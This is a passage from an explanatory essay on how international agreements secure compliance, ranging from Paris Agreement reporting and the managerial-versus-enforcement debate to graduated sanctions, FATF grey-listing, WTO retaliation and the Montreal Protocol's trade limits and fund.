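Supporters of the Paris system argue that many governments had never counted their emissions properly before. allAfrica's *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability At Sb62* reports that an international fund has paid for work on 163 reports in 111 countries, and that the secretariat has certified 1,700 reviewers. In Rwanda, a project trained more than 50 local staff, partly to reduce the country's dependence on expensive foreign consultants. Poor countries also have an incentive to report, because the reports document the aid they need. According to Hindustan Times' *Transparency reports show huge finance gap but progress on Paris Agreement*, 37 countries put their needs at about $3.4 trillion, while 49 reported receiving $61 billion.

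This is good evidence that reporting leads to better reports. Supporters also expect voters, campaigners and courts to use the published figures against their own governments, but the evidence for that is weaker. In May 2024 the High Court in London ruled that the British government's plan for meeting its carbon targets was unlawful. The campaigners who brought the case relied on the Climate Change Act, a British law passed seven years before the Paris Agreement. Without such a law, a government can file an excellent report and still face no consequences at home for missing its targets.

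The case against relying on reporting without penalties is that emissions have not fallen nearly enough. Current pledges would cut them by 6 per cent by 2035, compared with the roughly 60 per cent needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. *Five years of fighting climate change haven't done much* (2026), an Associated Press article in The New Indian Express, describes a report that attributes the lack of progress over five years partly to plans that governments never carried out. COP31 then ended without a deal, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *‘Disappointing’: Delegates react after COP31 climate talks end without deal* (2026).

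The effect of Paris reporting on emissions is still unknown because the system has not yet completed one full round. Emissions from 81 reporting countries rose by 15.6 per cent between 2005 and 2021, according to VTC News, but that was before any country had filed a Paris report, so the rise does not measure the system's effect. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review does harm. They would keep it and add agreements on trade or new technology, whose benefits members could withhold from countries that refuse to cut emissions.

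## Do agreements need enforcement to change behaviour?

Like the Paris Agreement, most treaties have no penalties, and states mostly comply with them anyway. Scholars have disagreed since the early 1990s about what this shows. The managerial school concludes that governments seldom need the threat of punishment. Its critics argue that governments comply because they rarely commit to anything difficult.

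### Violations without bad faith

Chayes and Chayes (1993) made the best-known case for the managerial view in *On Compliance*, which attributes most violations to three causes other than bad faith. Governments may interpret ambiguous treaty wording differently. They may lack the money, staff or expertise to do what they promised. Or social and economic conditions may change between the signing and the deadline. Sanctions fix none of these problems. If a country breaks a fishing agreement because it has no trained inspectors, for example, trade sanctions won't provide them.

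Managerialists also think that punishment does damage. Only major powers can impose sanctions alone, and sanctions work best against poor, weak countries, so using them looks illegitimate. Retaliating in kind can harm states that kept the rules, as when a state answers illegal pollution by polluting more and its neighbours suffer. A reprisal for a minor breach may also start a long exchange of reprisals that does far more harm than the breach did.

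Managerialists prefer to treat a violation as a shared problem. The parties would settle disputes about wording, give money and technical help to governments that need it, and publish more about everyone's conduct. Managerialists also expect transparency to deter deliberate cheating, since a state has less to gain from cheating if others will probably notice. The Paris Agreement's compliance committee, which sends letters and offers help, works much as they recommend.

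### Easy music

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is generally good and that enforcement has played little visible part in it. They dispute the conclusion that enforcement is therefore unnecessary, using an analogy with school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether music budget cuts have done any harm. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and 15 in a district that made no cuts. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. She can learn little from counting mistakes unless she also allows for the difficulty of the pieces.

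Governments choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A high compliance rate may therefore reflect that choice and be poor evidence of how states would behave under more demanding treaties. Fearon's account of bargaining also implies this selection effect. To allow for it, Downs and his co-authors compare treaties by their depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

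A model of tariffs shows why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Two countries each charge a tariff of 100 per cent, the level each government prefers for political reasons, and consider a treaty under which both cut it by the same amount. Each government gains from the other's cut. It loses almost nothing from its own first small cut, but loses more from each further one. For small cuts, doubling the size of the cut roughly doubles what each government gains from the treaty but quadruples what it could gain by cheating.

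Suppose that after any violation both countries go back to high tariffs for k years and then resume the treaty. In the notation of the prisoner's dilemma, a cheat gains an extra T − R in the first year and loses R − P in each year of punishment. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

With a δ of 0.95, longer punishments can deter much larger temptations.

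| Length of punishment | Largest gain from cheating it can deter, as a multiple of the treaty's yearly benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.95 |
| 2 years | 1.85 |
| 10 years | 7.6 |
| Permanent | 19 |

In Downs and colleagues' example, a tariff cut of 5 per cent needs the threat of a two-year punishment for cheating. Even the threat of permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent, however much both countries would gain from a larger one. The 37 per cent figure depends on the payoffs they assumed and is not a forecast for real trade. But deeper cooperation needs harsher punishment wherever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying.

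### Do deeper treaties have stronger penalties?

Much of the arms control record fits the argument. SALT II, the 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, required cuts in missile launchers and bombers but let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The INF Treaty fits less well, because it eliminated a class of missiles without any written penalty. Downs and his co-authors reply that the Soviet political system changed so much that nobody can tell what the country would have built without the treaty. That reply is weak, because the treaty was signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. A better one is that each side could respond to cheating by rearming. Dai, another political scientist, credits Downs and his co-authors with showing that the expectation of such a response helped sustain some agreements between the two countries.

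Trade agreements deepened over several decades, and their enforcement became stronger. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. The Uruguay Round of negotiations removed many more trade barriers and replaced the GATT's dispute procedure with the World Trade Organization's, under which rulings took effect unless every member rejected them. If the loser neither changed its policy nor offered compensation, the winner automatically received permission to retaliate.

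Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reports a broader test that he and two colleagues ran on 50 multilateral environmental agreements from a UN register, all in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five allowed responses too vague to classify, such as "appropriate action". The other ten provided for specific sanctions, fines or enforcement through domestic law. The researchers scored each agreement for strength of enforcement and for depth, measured by how much members' behaviour had changed since the signing. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

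The correlation is strong, but it does not show that enforcement caused the changes. Downs calls the depth scores crude. They count every change since the signing, so a treaty gets credit for cuts that a cheaper technology would have brought anyway. They also measure what members did rather than what the treaty demanded, so a demanding treaty that everyone ignored would count as shallow. And with only ten clearly enforced agreements, a few misjudged scores could alter the result considerably. The correlation is better evidence that governments believe penalties help. They tend to put penalties into the agreements that go with large changes in behaviour, though Downs admits that their belief could be wrong.

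He also questions two pieces of managerial evidence. The first is that states rarely punish violations. Punishment may be irrelevant, but the threat may also work so well that nobody has to carry it out, just as a road may produce few speeding fines because drivers slow down for the camera. The second is that violations have innocent causes, such as vague wording or a lack of resources. But negotiators often leave a clause vague because they could not agree on a clear one, and a government that spends little on carrying out a treaty may have chosen to. Paying such a government to comply can reward it for falling short.

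Some scholars go further than the managerialists and argue that penalties scare states away, whereas a weak agreement that includes everyone will grow stronger as its members talk and learn. From the same 50 agreements, Downs compared 14 that began weak and inclusive with seven that began small and strict and admitted other states later. Nearly a third of the weak, inclusive agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The strict ones typically achieved more, and their membership still grew by an average of 308 per cent. However, seven agreements is a small sample, and an agreement with few original members can grow by a large percentage after admitting only a few more.

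### Oil from ships

Oil pollution from tankers offers a better comparison, because governments have tried two kinds of rule against it. After delivering their cargo, tankers take on seawater as ballast to keep them stable on the return voyage. They used to carry this water in their empty cargo tanks and then pump it, mixed with leftover oil, into the sea. From 1954, international rules limited these discharges. To prove a violation, a patrol usually had to catch the ship in the act, and often only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute. Between 1954 and 1978, discharges were roughly three to 30 times the legal limit, according to figures that Downs and his co-authors take from the political scientist Ronald Mitchell.

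In 1978 governments agreed to regulate equipment as well. Tankers would need segregated ballast tanks, which hold only seawater, so that ballast never touches oil. Owners had good reason to avoid installing the tanks, which were expensive and left less room for cargo, but compliance was "almost perfect".

Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, attributes the difference to the design of the rules, since both sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same period and gave owners strong economic reasons to disobey. An inspector can see in port whether a ship has the right tanks. Under the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, 1973*, known as MARPOL, the inspector normally checks only the ship's certificate, and looks further only if there are clear grounds for doubting it. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without a valid certificate. Detention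 cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than a typical fine.

Suppose an illegal discharge carries a $10,000 fine and patrols catch one offender in a hundred. The expected penalty is $100. If a ship without the right tanks has a 90 per cent chance of a five-day detention costing its owner $100,000, the expected penalty is $90,000.

Both schools cite this case as support. As managerialists recommend, the equipment rule made violations visible, relied on inspections that governments could already carry out cheaply, and prevented most violations instead of punishing them afterwards. But it also carried a much more serious penalty, detention. On balance the case favours Downs and colleagues, because owners made a costly change under a rule that ports could enforce, after ignoring a rule that hardly anybody could enforce. Detention alone, though, would not have deterred violations that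 nobody could see. Violations became easier to see at the same time as the penalty became more serious, so the comparison cannot show how much either change would have achieved alone. The penalty also fell on shipowners and not on governments, which may have made ports more willing to use it.

Equipment rules work less well when crews can bypass the equipment. Ships must pass bilge water, the oily water that collects at the bottom of the hull, through a separator before discharging it. A separator is much easier to bypass than a tank built into the hull, and some crews do so and falsify the logbook. The environmental group SkyTruth (2020) cites an estimate that 5,000 to 7,500 vessels a year discharge untreated bilge water.

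### Leaving enforcement out on purpose

States could put penalties into far more treaties than they do. In *The Design of International Agreements*, Guzman (2003) thinks they often leave them out because penalties between states leave the parties worse off overall. If a builder breaks a contract, a court makes the builder pay the customer, who gains what the builder loses. A state that breaks a treaty mainly loses reputation, and the other party gains little from that.

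In Guzman's example, two states each get a payoff of 5 if both comply with a treaty and 0 if both violate it. Adding a tribunal makes compliance more likely, but if they violate the treaty anyway, each loses 2 because the tribunal's rulings damage their reputations.

| | Chance that both comply | Expected payoff for each state |
|---|---|---|
| No tribunal | 50% | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| Tribunal with a small effect | 60% | 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2 |
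| Tribunal with a larger effect | 70% | 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.9 |

The tribunal is worth having only if it raises the chance of compliance above about 64 per cent. States that expect to break a treaty fairly often, whatever the penalty, may therefore prefer a treaty without penalties.

In an earlier survey of 100 treaties, Guzman had found provisions for resolving disputes in only 20, and 12 of those were investment treaties. The investment treaties fit his theory well, because the compensation a state pays for mistreating a foreign investor goes to the investor. He does not explain why states almost never agree to pay one another damages, even though doing so would solve the problem he describes.

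Downs suggests a more political motive. Governments in the GATT wanted other countries to keep their markets open, but knew they might want to protect some of their own industries in a bad recession. Weak penalties discouraged routine cheating but still let a government cheat when pressure at home was strong enough. If either explanation is right, states sometimes leave penalties out even though they know penalties would improve compliance. The many treaties without penalties are then poor evidence that enforcement doesn't work.

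### What would settle the argument?

In a 1998 review, the political scientist Simmons found that the rival theories of compliance overlap more than the dispute between them suggests. Some agreements need no enforcement because nobody gains by breaking them. A country that ignores the common rules for transferring money between banks mostly makes its own transfers harder. Downs accepts that most agreements need little enforcement, and that joint problem-solving is often the best response when something goes wrong with them. He and his co-authors also say that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

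Managerialists rely on transparency to deter deliberate cheating, but transparency works best if somebody reacts to what it reveals. Between the world wars, American officials knew about or suspected some of Japan's violations of the naval limits, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively.

Both sides could probably agree to help governments that cannot comply and penalise those that choose not to. But the two are hard to tell apart, because a government that chooses not to comply has an incentive to claim that it cannot.

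The cleanest test would compare many agreements that demand equally large changes, some with penalties and some without. If the managerialists are right, states would comply with both kinds about equally well. Such comparisons are rare because governments usually attach penalties to their most demanding agreements. Downs points to some exceptions, including a long series of ambitious but weakly enforced fishing agreements under 11 international commissions. States often broke them, and many of the main offenders were rich countries that could have afforded to monitor their own fleets. However, these are isolated examples that he chose to support his argument.

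Researchers could also look at what happens after a violation. If vague wording caused it, the government should be quick to accept a clarification. If weak capacity caused it, the violation should stop once money and training arrive. A violation that continues after the wording has been clarified and the help has arrived is probably deliberate.

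## Why punish violations in steps?

When a state first appears to break an agreement, other governments often cannot tell whether it cheated deliberately, tried to comply and failed, or did not break the rules at all. Suppose two states both keep an agreement, but in each round each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly appearing to cheat. For two states over 50 rounds, the chance of no false alarm is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Under grim trigger, which ends cooperation at the first apparent violation, the agreement would probably collapse within 50 rounds even though neither state had broken it.

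Tit for tat is not much safer. If A wrongly thinks B cheated, A punishes B in the next round, B copies the punishment in the round after, and they keep taking turns punishing each other. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. If another false alarm occurs while they are alternating, both punish in the same round, and from then on each copies the other's punishment and gets 1 per round.

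### Shorter punishments and occasional forgiveness

One remedy is to end the punishment after a fixed time. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled a cartel whose members agree to limit output. The firms can see the market price but not one another's output, so they cannot tell whether a low price is due to cheating or weak demand. They respond to any price below a set level with a price war of fixed length, then return to the agreement. In the model nobody cheats, so every price war is caused by weak demand. The firms still have to fight these wars, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished.

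The same approach works for the two states. If their discount factor is 0.9 and real cheating is always detected, deterring it takes at least two rounds of mutual punishment. False alarms occur about once in 50 rounds, so the states cooperate about 96 per cent of the time. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compares limited retaliation with grim trigger when players make mistakes 2 per cent of the time, and also concludes that forgiveness is crucial for correcting errors.

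The other remedy is to let some violations pass. Under generous tit-for-tat, a player always answers cooperation with cooperation, but forgives a violation with probability g. A state that cheats once and then complies gains T − R in the round when it cheats. In the next round its partner punishes it with probability 1 − g, and it then gets S instead of R. For a very patient state, cheating does not pay if

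(1 − g)(R − S) ≥ T − R, so g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

A state could also cheat in every round, getting T when its partner forgives and P when it doesn't. That does not pay if

gT + (1 − g)P ≤ R, so g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

Both conditions have to hold, so the highest safe rate of forgiveness is one third. At that rate, a false alarm leads to an average of two acts of punishment before one side forgives. Less patient states need stricter partners, so the highest safe rate falls to about a quarter when the discount factor is 0.9.

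Too much forgiveness encourages occasional cheating. If a state forgave half of all violations, its rival could cheat every other round, collecting 5 when it cheated and an average of 1.5 when it complied. The rival would average 3.25, more than it would get by always complying, and the forgiving state would average 2.

Other forgiving rules can work too. Dal Bó (2012), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, studied "win-stay-lose-shift", in which players repeat their last move if it went well and change it if it did not. After a mistake, both players soon end up punishing each other, do badly, and switch back to cooperating. The rule holds up well against rival strategies when players are patient and mistakes are rare. Accurate monitoring still matters, even with forgiving rules. In simulations from *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), cooperation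 was much less likely to emerge at higher error rates.

### What repeated alarms reveal

Governments don't choose at random which violations to forgive, but they can get a similar result by responding mildly to a first alarm and more harshly to later ones. With a 1 per cent error rate, an honest state has about a 40 per cent chance of setting off at least one false alarm in 50 rounds, but only a 1.4 per cent chance of setting off three or more. A state that cheats in every round, and gets caught half the time, reaches its third alarm after six rounds on average. A severe penalty at the third alarm would therefore fall mostly on cheats, though each could cheat for several rounds first.

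Punishing violations in steps only works if errors in detecting them are independent. The American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests shared a bias, so repeated false alarms looked like a pattern of violations.

### Village fines

The best-known evidence for graduated enforcement comes from villages. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom identified eight principles common to long-lasting arrangements for sharing forests, fisheries and irrigation water. One was graduated sanctions, meaning penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. In 1621, for example, the Dutch commons of Exel set a fine of six stuivers for each sheep over the limit. The fine doubled for a second offence, and officials would set the penalty for a third.

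*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested the principles on 77 cases from later research. Only 36 had clear information about both graduated sanctions and the outcome.

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Graduated sanctions present** | 13 | 7 |
| **Graduated sanctions absent** | 4 | 12 |

Among communities with graduated sanctions, 65 per cent succeeded, compared with 25 per cent of those without them. A link this strong would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. But communities without graduated sanctions may have had harsh penalties, flat fines or no penalties, so the comparison does not show that graduated sanctions work better than penalties of uniform severity. Having accountable monitors was much more closely associated with success. Of the 28 communities whose monitors were users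 themselves or answered to users, 27 succeeded, compared with two of the ten without such monitors.

A scale of penalties on paper is not enough. Cox and colleagues describe three Indian forest communities that all had one, but only the successful community applied it strictly. They also cite research from Zimbabwe, where villagers sharing water preferred negotiating a consensus to imposing penalties.

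Fijnanda van Klingeren and Vincent Buskens ran an experiment comparing strict sanctions with graduated ones, in which the punishment depended on how often a player had broken the rules before. According to collective-action.info's *Preventing overexploitation of common-pool resources with sanctioning*, graduated sanctions were more effective in the long term. The results only partly supported letting groups choose their own system instead of having one imposed on them.

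The historical record gives less support to graduated sanctions. De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking sanctioning seriously*, examined the written rules of 24 long-lived commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England. The share of graduated sanctions was 7 per cent in the Dutch commons, 1 per cent in the Spanish and zero in the English. Fewer than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried any sanction, compared with 79 per cent in England. De Moor and colleagues suggest that Dutch and Spanish users needed fewer penalties because they had more say in making the rules.

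These commons lasted for generations with few stepped penalties, so graduated sanctions cannot be essential. Such sanctions may still have been used more often than the records suggest, because a quiet warning before the first fine would not have been recorded. De Moor and colleagues also put Spanish penalties that varied with the circumstances or the offender's status in a separate category. Some of these may have depended on the seriousness of the offence, which is part of what Ostrom meant by graduated sanctions.

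### From evaluation to black list

Some international bodies also punish violations in steps. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Its network covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026).

| Step | What happens | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Assessors rate a country's laws and how well they work, and the country gets a timetable for fixing the main gaps | The United States received a three-year timetable in December |
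| Grey list | The country commits itself to an action plan with deadlines and comes under closer monitoring | 18 countries |
| Black list | The FATF calls for extra checks on dealings with the country | Myanmar |
| Black list with countermeasures | The FATF also calls for countermeasures, such as limits on financial dealings | Iran and North Korea |

A country leaves the grey list after it completes its plan and inspectors confirm the reforms on site. Monaco left on 30 October 2026, two years and four months after joining the list. WebTimeMedias' *Monaco sort de la liste grise du GAFI* (2026) reports that the country passed nine laws and expanded its financial intelligence unit from 20 staff to 80. The legislative work began in 2023, when a regional body put Monaco under closer review, so the threat of listing probably prompted some of the reforms.

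Most of the economic harm from an FATF listing comes from foreign banks and investors, who check transactions with the listed country more closely or take their business elsewhere. The FATF itself does not impose fines. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, the economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. The estimate is uncertain because countries with weak controls may have other problems that deter investors. If it is roughly right, grey-listing is a severe penalty, although it is formally an early step.

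The FATF does not control how severe the effects of grey-listing are. FATF's *grey list* (2026) says that listing does not call for extra checks, and asks banks not to cut off whole classes of customers. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) also tells American banks that listing alone does not require extra checks on every customer with links to the country. But a bank that fears a fine for missing dirty money may find it cheaper to turn these customers away.

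The later steps are less certain to follow. By June 2026, Cameroon and Haiti had missed all their deadlines but were still on the grey list, Haiti five years after making its commitment. That May, Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) reported that the FATF would consider countermeasures against Myanmar if it made no further progress by June. In October, the FATF repeated the warning with a new deadline of February 2027. Giving a country in crisis more time may be sensible, but governments learn from repeated extensions that deadlines are negotiable.

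Critics complain that the FATF's system punishes poor countries for being poor. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* quotes the FATF's president, Giles Thomson, as saying that assessors rated effectiveness as low for 84 per cent of outcomes in the least developed countries. A government that can barely staff its courts will struggle to prosecute complex financial crime, and losing foreign capital won't make that easier. The FATF agreed in October to give these countries more support and a more proportionate approach while keeping its standards.

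### Retaliation in trade

The World Trade Organization (WTO) also makes governments take several steps before they retaliate. The complaining country must first hold talks with the other side. If the talks fail, a panel rules on the dispute, and the loser can appeal. A government that loses gets a reasonable period to change its policy, and the two sides can negotiate compensation. The winner may raise its own tariffs only after this, by an amount equivalent to the harm it is suffering. Arbitrators settle disputes over the amount.

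The limit on retaliation prevents a small dispute from becoming a trade war. In 1999, for instance, arbitrators let the United States retaliate against European goods worth $116.8 million a year because the European Union banned beef from cattle treated with hormones. The United States put 100 per cent tariffs on products such as Roquefort cheese, while the rest of its trade with the European Union, which was far larger, continued.

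Retaliation covers only current and future harm, so a government can often break the rules for a year or two without penalty. In March 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel. It lifted them 21 months later, after losing its appeal and as the EU prepared to retaliate. The threat of retaliation probably helped end the violation, but foreign steelmakers received nothing for the sales they had already lost.

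The WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the case. The ruling then never takes effect, and the winner does not get permission to retaliate. The earlier steps also become less effective, because a government has less reason to settle if its opponent may never reach the last step, retaliation. The EU, China and some other members set up a substitute appeals procedure in 2020, but it binds only the governments that join.

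### When a penalty becomes a price

The EU kept its beef ban and put up with the American tariffs for years. Brewster (2013), in *Pricing Compliance*, argues that this can happen when a treaty limits penalties to the harm done. If other governments see such a penalty as a fair price for a violation rather than a condemnation of it, a state that pays can break the treaty and still look cooperative. Its reputation may suffer less than if the treaty had no formal penalty.

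Brewster thinks governments sometimes want penalties to work as a price, since they will accept more demanding rules if they can buy their way out in an emergency. This resembles Downs's explanation for weak penalties in the old trade system. A price does little harm when the violator can repay the money its victim lost, but it is a poor design for an agreement that depends on nobody breaking it.

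This objection applies especially to graduated enforcement because the first step is deliberately mild. If the penalty for a first offence is a warning, every member can violate the agreement once almost without consequence. If many do so in the same year, the agreement can fail before anyone reaches the second step. Rules can reduce the problem by making the offender undo the violation and by keeping it on record, so that the next one brings a heavier penalty. A first offence can also lead to extra inspections, which are a small burden on an honest state but make further cheating much harder.

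### Who does the punishing?

Penalties don't deter violations if every government leaves it to others to impose them. Yang (2006), in *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good*, points out that when one member enforces a treaty, all members benefit, whether or not they help enforce it. Suppose that punishing a violator would cost $5 million and that restoring compliance would be worth $2 million to each of ten members. The group would gain $15 million overall, but a member that acted alone would lose $3 million. According to Yang, the vast majority of treaty violations go unanswered. In about 30 years, the treaty on trade in endangered species had several significant cases of noncompliance, but no member ever took a dispute through the treaty's formal legal procedure.

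Members can share the burden of punishing by deciding together, but then they have to agree. In *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game* (van Miltenburg, Buskens and colleagues, 2014), players contributed to a common pool under different rules for punishment. Contributions were highest when individuals could punish on their own, lower when punishment needed a majority and lowest when it needed everyone's consent. Groups often failed to agree. The UN Security Council has a similar problem, since any of its five permanent members can veto enforcement. By Yang's count, the Council authorised military force once and economic sanctions twice between its founding and 1990.

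The FATF and the WTO partly avoid this difficulty. Banks avoid risky countries to protect themselves, so no government has to volunteer to punish them. In a trade dispute, the injured country itself retaliates, and the industries its tariffs protect may welcome them.

Neither arrangement works as well against a powerful state. Yang writes that only powerful nations can use reprisals effectively, because the target may hit back. In 2007 WTO arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to impose $21 million a year in retaliation against the United States in a dispute over online gambling. Tariffs from such a small country would have hurt its own consumers far more than American exporters. The arbitrators let it suspend American intellectual property rights instead, but the United States still did not open its market.

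It is harder to judge whether the FATF favours large countries. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but Russia is not on the black list. Its December 2026 evaluation of the United States criticised rules that exempt companies formed there from reporting their real owners. The United States went into enhanced follow-up, a closer form of review, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). That looks lenient for a gap that criminals anywhere can use, but it is weak evidence of favouritism because the country also scored well on nine of 11 measures of effectiveness. The treatment of a powerful country with poor scores would be a better test. Even if the FATF listed such a country, banks could hardly avoid it if they used its currency every day.

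### When the first violation is too dangerous

A mild first response makes sense only if there will be time for a second. If a country exceeds a fishing quota, other members can warn it this year and penalise it next year. But a state that has made its other preparations can turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so a letter with a 90-day deadline would be useless. Responding in steps suits violations whose harm builds up slowly or can be undone. It is dangerous when one violation could give a state a lasting advantage, or cause irreparable damage, before the others impose a serious penalty.

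Even then, the alarm may be false. Let p be the chance that it is real, D the extra damage from responding mildly to a real violation, and C the damage from punishing an innocent state. A harsh response is better on average if

pD > (1 − p)C.

In the earlier example, where only 27 per cent of alarms were real, D would have to be more than 2.7 times C. A possible secret bomb could easily meet that condition, but a late report would not. If the harsh response were a military attack, C could also be very large.

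Governments can often avoid this choice by responding quickly without doing anything irreversible. They can demand access within hours, seal the suspect material or stop deliveries while inspectors check. If the state refuses, they can move straight to severe penalties. Governments need to agree beforehand on which violations justify skipping steps, because during a crisis the accused state will insist that its case is minor.

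## How do mutual benefit and redundancy keep an agreement going?

Governments seldom need to punish a member that does better inside an agreement than outside it. The best-known treaty designed on this principle is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. This layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, fridges and insulating foam, could destroy the ozone.

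The protocol has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. It has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extends the limits to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. By November 2026, 176 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*.

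### Making it costly to stay out

Every country benefits from the ozone layer, whoever pays to protect it, so each would prefer that the others pay. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett analysed when environmental treaties are self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose 100 countries use a chemical, and giving it up costs a country 5 but is worth 2 to every country, including itself. If all of them gave it up, each would gain 195. But a treaty with no other incentives would keep only three members. Each of the three gets 6 − 5 = 1. If one left, the other two would get 4 − 5 = −1 by continuing, so they would stop, and the leaver would lose its gain of 1. With four members, each gets 8 − 5 = 3, but one that left would get 6, because the other three would still gain by continuing. Barrett concluded that such treaties attract many members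 mainly when they achieve little more than countries would have done alone.

The Montreal Protocol changed these payoffs by restricting trade. The original text required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect (Official Journal of the European Communities, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1988). Later rules also covered exports, and products containing the chemicals, such as fridges. A country that stayed out would therefore lose customers and suppliers as more of its trading partners joined.

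The treaty also gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra costs of switching to substitutes. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it.

In the example, joining costs a country 5 and brings it a benefit of 2, so the net cost is 3. Suppose the trade limits cost an outsider 6 times the share of other countries that are members. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, a ten-year delay reduces the net cost of joining to about 1.8. Suppose also that the fund pays a country 1.5 when it gives up the chemical.

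| Terms of membership | Share of other countries that must be members before joining pays |
|---|---|
| Trade limits only | 50% |
| Trade limits and a ten-year delay | 30% |
| Trade limits and a payment | 25% |
| All three | 15% |

Below these shares, staying out is still the better choice, so trade limits do little for a treaty that starts small. The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it.

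China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had agreed to create the fund. Both had asked for financial help, so the money probably mattered. But the trade limits were taking effect in the same years, and two countries are too few to separate their influence from the fund's.

The fund is now shrinking. Members provided a record $965 million for 2024–2026. For 2027–2029, the treaty's technical panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. That is 28 per cent less than the previous total and little more than half the panel's lowest estimate.

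### Help, caution, suspension

A country that misses its limits usually gets help first. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure (1998)*, any member with doubts about another can submit them, with supporting information, to the secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff. The secretariat has two weeks to forward the complaint to the country concerned. A country can also report itself. An implementation committee then looks for a solution and makes recommendations to the full membership.

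The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* sets out the possible responses. Members can provide money, technology, training or help with collecting data. They can also issue a caution or suspend some of a country's rights under the treaty, including the rights to trade in the chemicals and receive funding. Suspension hurts a country only because membership is valuable, so the trade limits and the fund make the threat of suspension more credible.

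Many cases begin when a country reports its own breach. In 2025 Israel reported that its 2024 consumption of HCFCs, an earlier group of CFC substitutes, was more than twice its limit. The committee noted that Israel was preparing a plan to return to compliance, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

In 1995 Russia said it could not stop using CFCs by the 1996 deadline for industrialised countries. Members supported international funding for the phase-out but tied it to progress reports, and they restricted Russia's CFC exports. Russia closed its CFC plants at the end of 2000, almost five years late. The case shows that conditional help can work but can be slow.

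### The gas that stopped falling on schedule

The procedure depends on somebody noticing a violation. Production of CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam, was supposed to end by 2010, and countries had reported production close to zero since 2006. CFC-11 still leaked from old foam and equipment, which experts call the bank, but scientists expected these leaks to dwindle.

Scientists can estimate the world's CFC-11 emissions from the amount of the gas in the air. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys roughly 100,000 tonnes of it a year. If the amount in the air falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released about 50,000 tonnes.

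Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 declined steadily from 2002 to 2012, after which the decline slowed by about half. They estimated that emissions had risen from 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000.

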